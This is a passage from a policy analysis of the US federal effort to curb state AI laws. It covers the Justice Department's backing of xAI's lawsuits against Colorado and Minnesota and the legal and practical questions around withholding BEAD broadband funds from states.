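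The department did not use the order's leading argument, which was based on the commerce clause. Cooper and colleagues noted that its complaint contained nothing about the law's effects on other states, even though xAI had already raised the commerce clause. The reason may be partly procedural, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene in equal protection cases about race, sex and some other traits. The department's lawyers may also have shared Bullock's doubts about the commerce argument. A victory in Colorado would have been of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which concern catastrophic risk rather than discrimination.

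It is also unclear whether the task force ran the case. The Justice Department's press release (2026) did not mention the task force. It first quoted Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division, who attacked "woke DEI ideology". The January memo does not list that division among the task force's members, although it lets the attorney general add others. The release also quoted Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division, whose complaint that such laws "force AI models to produce false results" closely follows the order's wording. The intervention was clearly in line with the order, whoever in the department ran it.

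Colorado offered little resistance. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continued. xAI agreed not to ask for one until Weiser finished writing the detailed rules. On 27 April a magistrate judge temporarily halted the state's investigations and enforcement. Because Weiser had already agreed to wait, the pause is weak evidence of the strength of the constitutional claims.

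Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May, 20 days after the department intervened and before the court had ruled on any of those claims. The administration had got rid of the law it most disliked. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on the state's lawmakers, but they also faced a 30 June deadline and two years of complaints. Polis had even supported broad federal preemption as a way to get rid of the law. Colorado is therefore a poor guide to how a state that wants to keep its law would respond.

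### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota wants to keep HF 1606, which bars the owners of websites, apps and software from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts where the original photo did not. The state Senate passed it unanimously and only one member of the House did not support it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). A company can face a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. Grok had caused an outcry in late 2025, when people used it to make sexualized images of others, including minors, without their consent.

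On 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. Its only claim was that the law restricted too much speech. xAI argued that the law needed exceptions for consent, artistic expression and parody, and that the company's terms already banned nude images of real people made without consent. Minnesota replied that such terms were not enough while users could still make the images.

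On 18 August, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in this case, a document that lets the federal government give its views in a lawsuit it has not joined. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but did not ask the judge to block the law. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* quotes the department's warning that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", a phrase from the executive order's opening section.

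The order's policy arguments had thus reached court, but the department still did not claim preemption. It pointed to the federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. That Act applies after someone reports an image, while Minnesota's law is meant to stop AI tools from making such images. A company can obey both laws, and a state law does not conflict with a federal one merely because it is stricter.

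Sacks had said that the administration would leave child safety rules alone. In its filing, the department did not ask the court to strike down Minnesota's law, but it did criticize the law, which the state defends as protecting children. Minnesota said that it had passed the law partly because of a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with tools like Grok's image generator.

Judge Donovan Frank refused three times to block the law. On 31 July, Frank denied an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to ask for one. On 4 September, Frank denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the same delay and because xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The ruling did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's case summary, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Days later, Frank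 also declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

The Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals took the opposite view on 2 October and put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it does not show that the judges agreed with anything in the Justice Department's statement. The order is still an encouraging sign for xAI's free speech claim, because courts normally consider a company's chances of winning before they grant an injunction.

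### Other cases up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have taken part in any other case against a state AI law, and the task force does not appear to have filed a lawsuit of its own. No court appears to have ruled on the department's equal protection claim against Colorado, on the FTC's theory of deception, or on the commerce argument in a case the department joined.

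In both cases where the department took a position, xAI had chosen which law to challenge and sued first. The company is also challenging AB 2013, California's law on training data, in a suit it filed in December 2025. A district judge refused to block that law, and by late April xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit. Cooper and colleagues suggested that the department's support in Colorado could encourage more companies to sue. If so, the order might have more effect through private lawsuits than through the task force's own, although so far the main company to sue is xAI, which was already doing so before the department stepped in.

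In November 2026 the department launched the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is easy to confuse with the AI Litigation Task Force. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, described the new unit's purpose as keeping "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The AI Litigation Task Force's only job under the order is to sue states.

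## Withholding federal money from states with AI laws

The order also threatens to withhold federal money from states over their AI laws. This could work faster than a lawsuit, which can take years and which the Justice Department has to win, because a state might give up an AI law rather than risk losing a grant. Bullock thought this part of the order had the most potential to affect state legislation.

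### How a state would lose money

The process starts with a list of "onerous" state AI laws, which section 4 of the order required the Commerce Department to produce within 90 days, by 11 March 2026. According to the Federal Register text, the list must include at least laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information.

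The order does not define "onerous". A listed law must conflict with the policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, but that phrase is just as vague, so the department has wide discretion. In February 2026 two Republicans in Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked the department to list their own states' best-known AI laws, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). The telecoms analyst Blair Levin expected state governments to lobby for a narrow definition.

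Section 5(a) penalizes states on the list by withholding some of their money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, also had until 11 March to issue a policy notice. The notice must make every listed state ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds are left over after a state has paid for building networks, and states had planned to spend them on things such as digital literacy classes and devices. Section 5(a) does not apply to the grants for building the networks. Because the notice covers only listed states, no state can become ineligible before the list exists.

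Section 5(b) covers far more money but requires less. It directs every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, where the agency has some choice about who receives the money, and to decide whether it may attach conditions about AI laws. The conditions would require a state without an offending law not to pass one, and a state that already had one to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. The section also covers laws that the Justice Department is challenging, so a lawsuit could endanger a state's grants before any judge had ruled.

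Bullock put federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Bullock thinks most of those grants are probably safe, because Congress did not expect agencies to withhold them over AI laws. Section 5(b) sets no deadline.

### The sums at stake

As of March 2026, about $21 billion of BEAD's money was going to deployment and about $21 billion was left over, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The surplus was this large partly because NTIA rewrote the program's rules in June 2025. It dropped a preference for fibre-optic cable, let cheaper satellite and wireless services compete for the work, and withdrew its approval for non-deployment spending.

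Shares of the $21 billion vary widely among the 56 states and territories because the formula depends mainly on how many places in each one lack broadband. An equal split would give each $375 million, but state lawmakers estimated that Texas and North Carolina would each have more than $1 billion left.

California has less than that. Its full BEAD allocation was about $1.86 billion, based on averages in Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. At the end of August 2026, the administration awarded the state $1.42 billion of this for deployment, according to Dayen (2026), *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. That leaves about $440 million at risk under the order.

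West Virginia has more to lose than California, with about a twentieth of the population. Its leftover BEAD money is roughly $570 million, or about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion state budget, based on figures in McGrail (2026), *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*. The threat is therefore weak against California, which has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Bullock quotes two conservative critics of the 2025 moratorium who had made the same point, that small rural states need BEAD money while California and New York can afford to refuse it and keep their laws.

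The Senate's proposal of June 2025 offered states $500 million in new BEAD funding, or just under $9 million each if split equally, in exchange for not enforcing their AI laws. Senator Cruz said the condition would apply only to the new money. Senator Cantwell disagreed, arguing in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text would let NTIA take back money it had already promised and reissue it with the AI condition attached, which would put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. Bullock read the final drafts as Cruz did. On that reading, the order threatens 42 times as much money as the Senate proposal, all of it already allocated by Congress.

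The proposal had a much stronger legal basis than the order because it would have changed the BEAD statute to permit the condition. The Senate rejected the proposal, so the order has to rely on the statute as Congress wrote it in 2021.

### Whether the law allows it

The BEAD statute, in the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, sets each state's share by formula. To get its share, a state sends NTIA a proposal. NTIA must decide whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the Act and falls within six permitted uses, such as building networks, mapping and helping people get online. If NTIA approves a state's final proposal, it "shall make available" the rest of that state's allocation. Money a state fails to use goes to other states under the same formula. NTIA may take back a grant for reasons such as waste, fraud or poor performance, but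 the statute does not mention state AI laws.

McGrail, a lawyer at the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues that the states have the better reading. NTIA is supposed to judge how a state plans to spend the money, and a state's AI laws are not part of that plan. If NTIA could deny a state its share over unrelated laws, Congress would have had little reason to write a formula. The power would also have no obvious limit. NTIA could punish a state for strict cryptocurrency rules on the theory that cryptocurrency, like AI, increases demand for fast connections.

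The government can reply that the statute is broadly worded. "Public interest" could cover a great deal, and the last of the six permitted uses is anything the head of NTIA considers necessary for the program's goals. AI services need fast networks, so a state law that holds back AI could make those networks less useful. The order tells NTIA to explain this link in its notice. Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, said the statute gives the head of the agency a lot of leeway and that a challenge on this ground could be difficult, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). In practice, though, the link is weak. Bullock could not imagine a realistic case where transparency rules for AI companies would much affect anyone's ability to build a broadband network.

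The government's best defence may be procedural. The statute exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. It also sends challenges to a single court in Washington, DC, and requires that court to uphold NTIA's decisions unless they involve corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. The court might therefore be unable to overturn a decision based on an honest misreading of the statute. States could answer that a decision beyond NTIA's powers is not a decision under the statute, but McGrail and Bullock describe this as a narrow exception.

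They could also make a constitutional argument. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Under *Dole*, a spending condition must serve the general welfare, be clear to the states in advance and relate to the purpose of the money. It must not require anything unconstitutional or put so much pressure on states that it compels them to accept. The Court found such compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). States that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, stood to lose all their existing Medicaid funding, which was more than 10% of a typical state's budget.

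The states have a weak argument that the plan coerces them. McGrail calculates that even the most exposed states would face a one-time loss of only 2 to 3% of a year's spending, though Bullock called the plan "arguably" coercive. The requirement that funding conditions be clear helps the states more, because nothing in the 2021 statute indicated that their AI laws might affect their broadband money. *Dole* and *NFIB* both concerned conditions that Congress had written, whereas NTIA would be adding this one, so the constitutional argument largely depends on what the statute authorizes. McGrail thinks that even an ambiguous statute would not be enough, because the Supreme Court's requirement of clear authorization on major questions also covers matters that states usually regulate.

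One recent ruling favours the states. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down conditions requiring recipients of transport grants to help enforce immigration law. The judge held that the Transportation Department had exceeded its statutory powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the limits on federal spending conditions. BEAD's special rules on court review would make a similar result harder to win under section 5(a), but those rules do not apply to other agencies' grants, so the ruling is a better guide to section 5(b).

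### What the Commerce Department has done

Some websites report that the Commerce Department published its list on time. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives the date as 11 March and names four "onerous" laws: Colorado's AI Act, California's SB 53 and AB 2013, and New York's RAISE Act. The entry's reference list is empty, and 11 March was the order's deadline, so someone probably mistook it for the publication date.

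Later reporting contradicts the claim. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the department had not completed or announced either the list or the BEAD conditions, and Jenner & Block's lawyers still found no list at the end of the month. On 30 June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on the notice and that the agency had not completed its review, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that the notice had still not come out by 29 September. Neither the list nor the notice appears to have come out by early December.

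No state appears to have lost a grant under section 5 either. NTIA has held back the leftover money from every state, regardless of its AI laws. In February the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that the money would go out "according to the statute", but was not "sufficiently familiar to answer" when one asked how the order fitted with that statute. NTIA then missed a March date for its general guidance on how states could spend the money. In April Lutnick expected a plan within two months, and in June Roth promised guidance "this summer".

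The delay has annoyed Republicans as well as Democrats. Senators Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana signed a bipartisan letter in September asking for the guidance. Earlier that month, NTIA had set aside part of the leftover money for a new round of network building but did not say how much, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Money moved into deployment leaves the pool that section 5(a) directs NTIA to deny to listed states. The next day, NTIA said that guidance on other uses was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

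NTIA has attached a different condition, "Condition 50", to BEAD's deployment grants. It bars a state that accepts the money from enforcing its own broadband rules against the internet providers that receive it. According to Dayen, this would suspend net neutrality and low-income pricing rules in California for 14 years. The state accepted its grant but said it still wanted to enforce some of those rules (Neenan (2026), *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

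Condition 50 does not concern AI, and a broadband grant has much more to do with rules for broadband companies than with AI laws. But California's decision fits Conway's prediction, made the day after Trump signed the order, that states would tolerate conditions they disliked rather than fight them. It also suggests that California might accept an AI condition on paper and then dispute its meaning.

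### Whether the threat deterred states

Bullock argued that the risk of losing BEAD money, or of waiting years for it during a lawsuit, might discourage some states even if they would eventually win. In *AI Executive Order Presentation*, Sehgal (2026) told Vermont's lawmakers in January that it was unclear whether NTIA had the authority to withhold the funds, and asked whether that mattered.

States kept passing AI laws. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 new ones by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, so those states passed more laws each on average. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, for the Associated Press, that lawmakers were returning with narrower bills after broader ones had failed.

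The drop in the number of states with new AI laws could be an effect of the order, but some of it is due to timing. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session on 1 July. Four states (Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota) hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so they had much less chance to pass anything in 2026 than in 2025. Republicans control the governorship and both chambers in three of the four. That could explain why a smaller share of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law (61%) than of those under full Democratic control (69%).

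If states held back from passing AI laws mainly for fear of losing BEAD money, those with the most to lose should have held back the most. The averages give only weak support for this. States with new AI laws had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, and states without them had $921 million, but California was in the second group only because its session had not finished. If California is counted as passing an AI law, as Brennen expected it to, the averages become about $780 million and $874 million. (Brennen's article gives these two figures the other way round, which does not fit the earlier averages.) Texas, which has a large allocation and had no regular session, also raises the second average. The averages also cover each state's whole allocation, while the order threatens only the money left over.

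Lawmakers also faced pressure from outside the order. Axios reported that White House officials were calling legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed, and Congress was still considering preemption. The totals don't separate bills that failed after such a call from bills that failed because of broadband money. The move to narrower bills isn't clear evidence of the order's effect either, since Levy attributes it to governors who had vetoed or otherwise derailed earlier bills as too hard on the industry.

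The order may have influenced which subjects states chose to legislate on. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, eight of them in states under full Republican control. In 2025, only California and New York had passed such laws. Many of the other new laws dealt with data centres. Section 8 exempts both child safety and data centres, and Brennen thinks the exemptions may have reassured lawmakers, even though they do not apply to section 5. However, both subjects would have been popular without the exemptions.

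Illinois is the clearest case of a state that the threat did not deter. Its legislators passed a safety bill for the most advanced AI models that goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring yearly outside audits. But Illinois is a large Democratic state, the kind Bullock expected to resist. The threat was always more likely to work in smaller Republican states. The best evidence that it worked there would be a bill that lawmakers dropped expressly to protect their BEAD money, but neither Brennen nor Levy identifies one.
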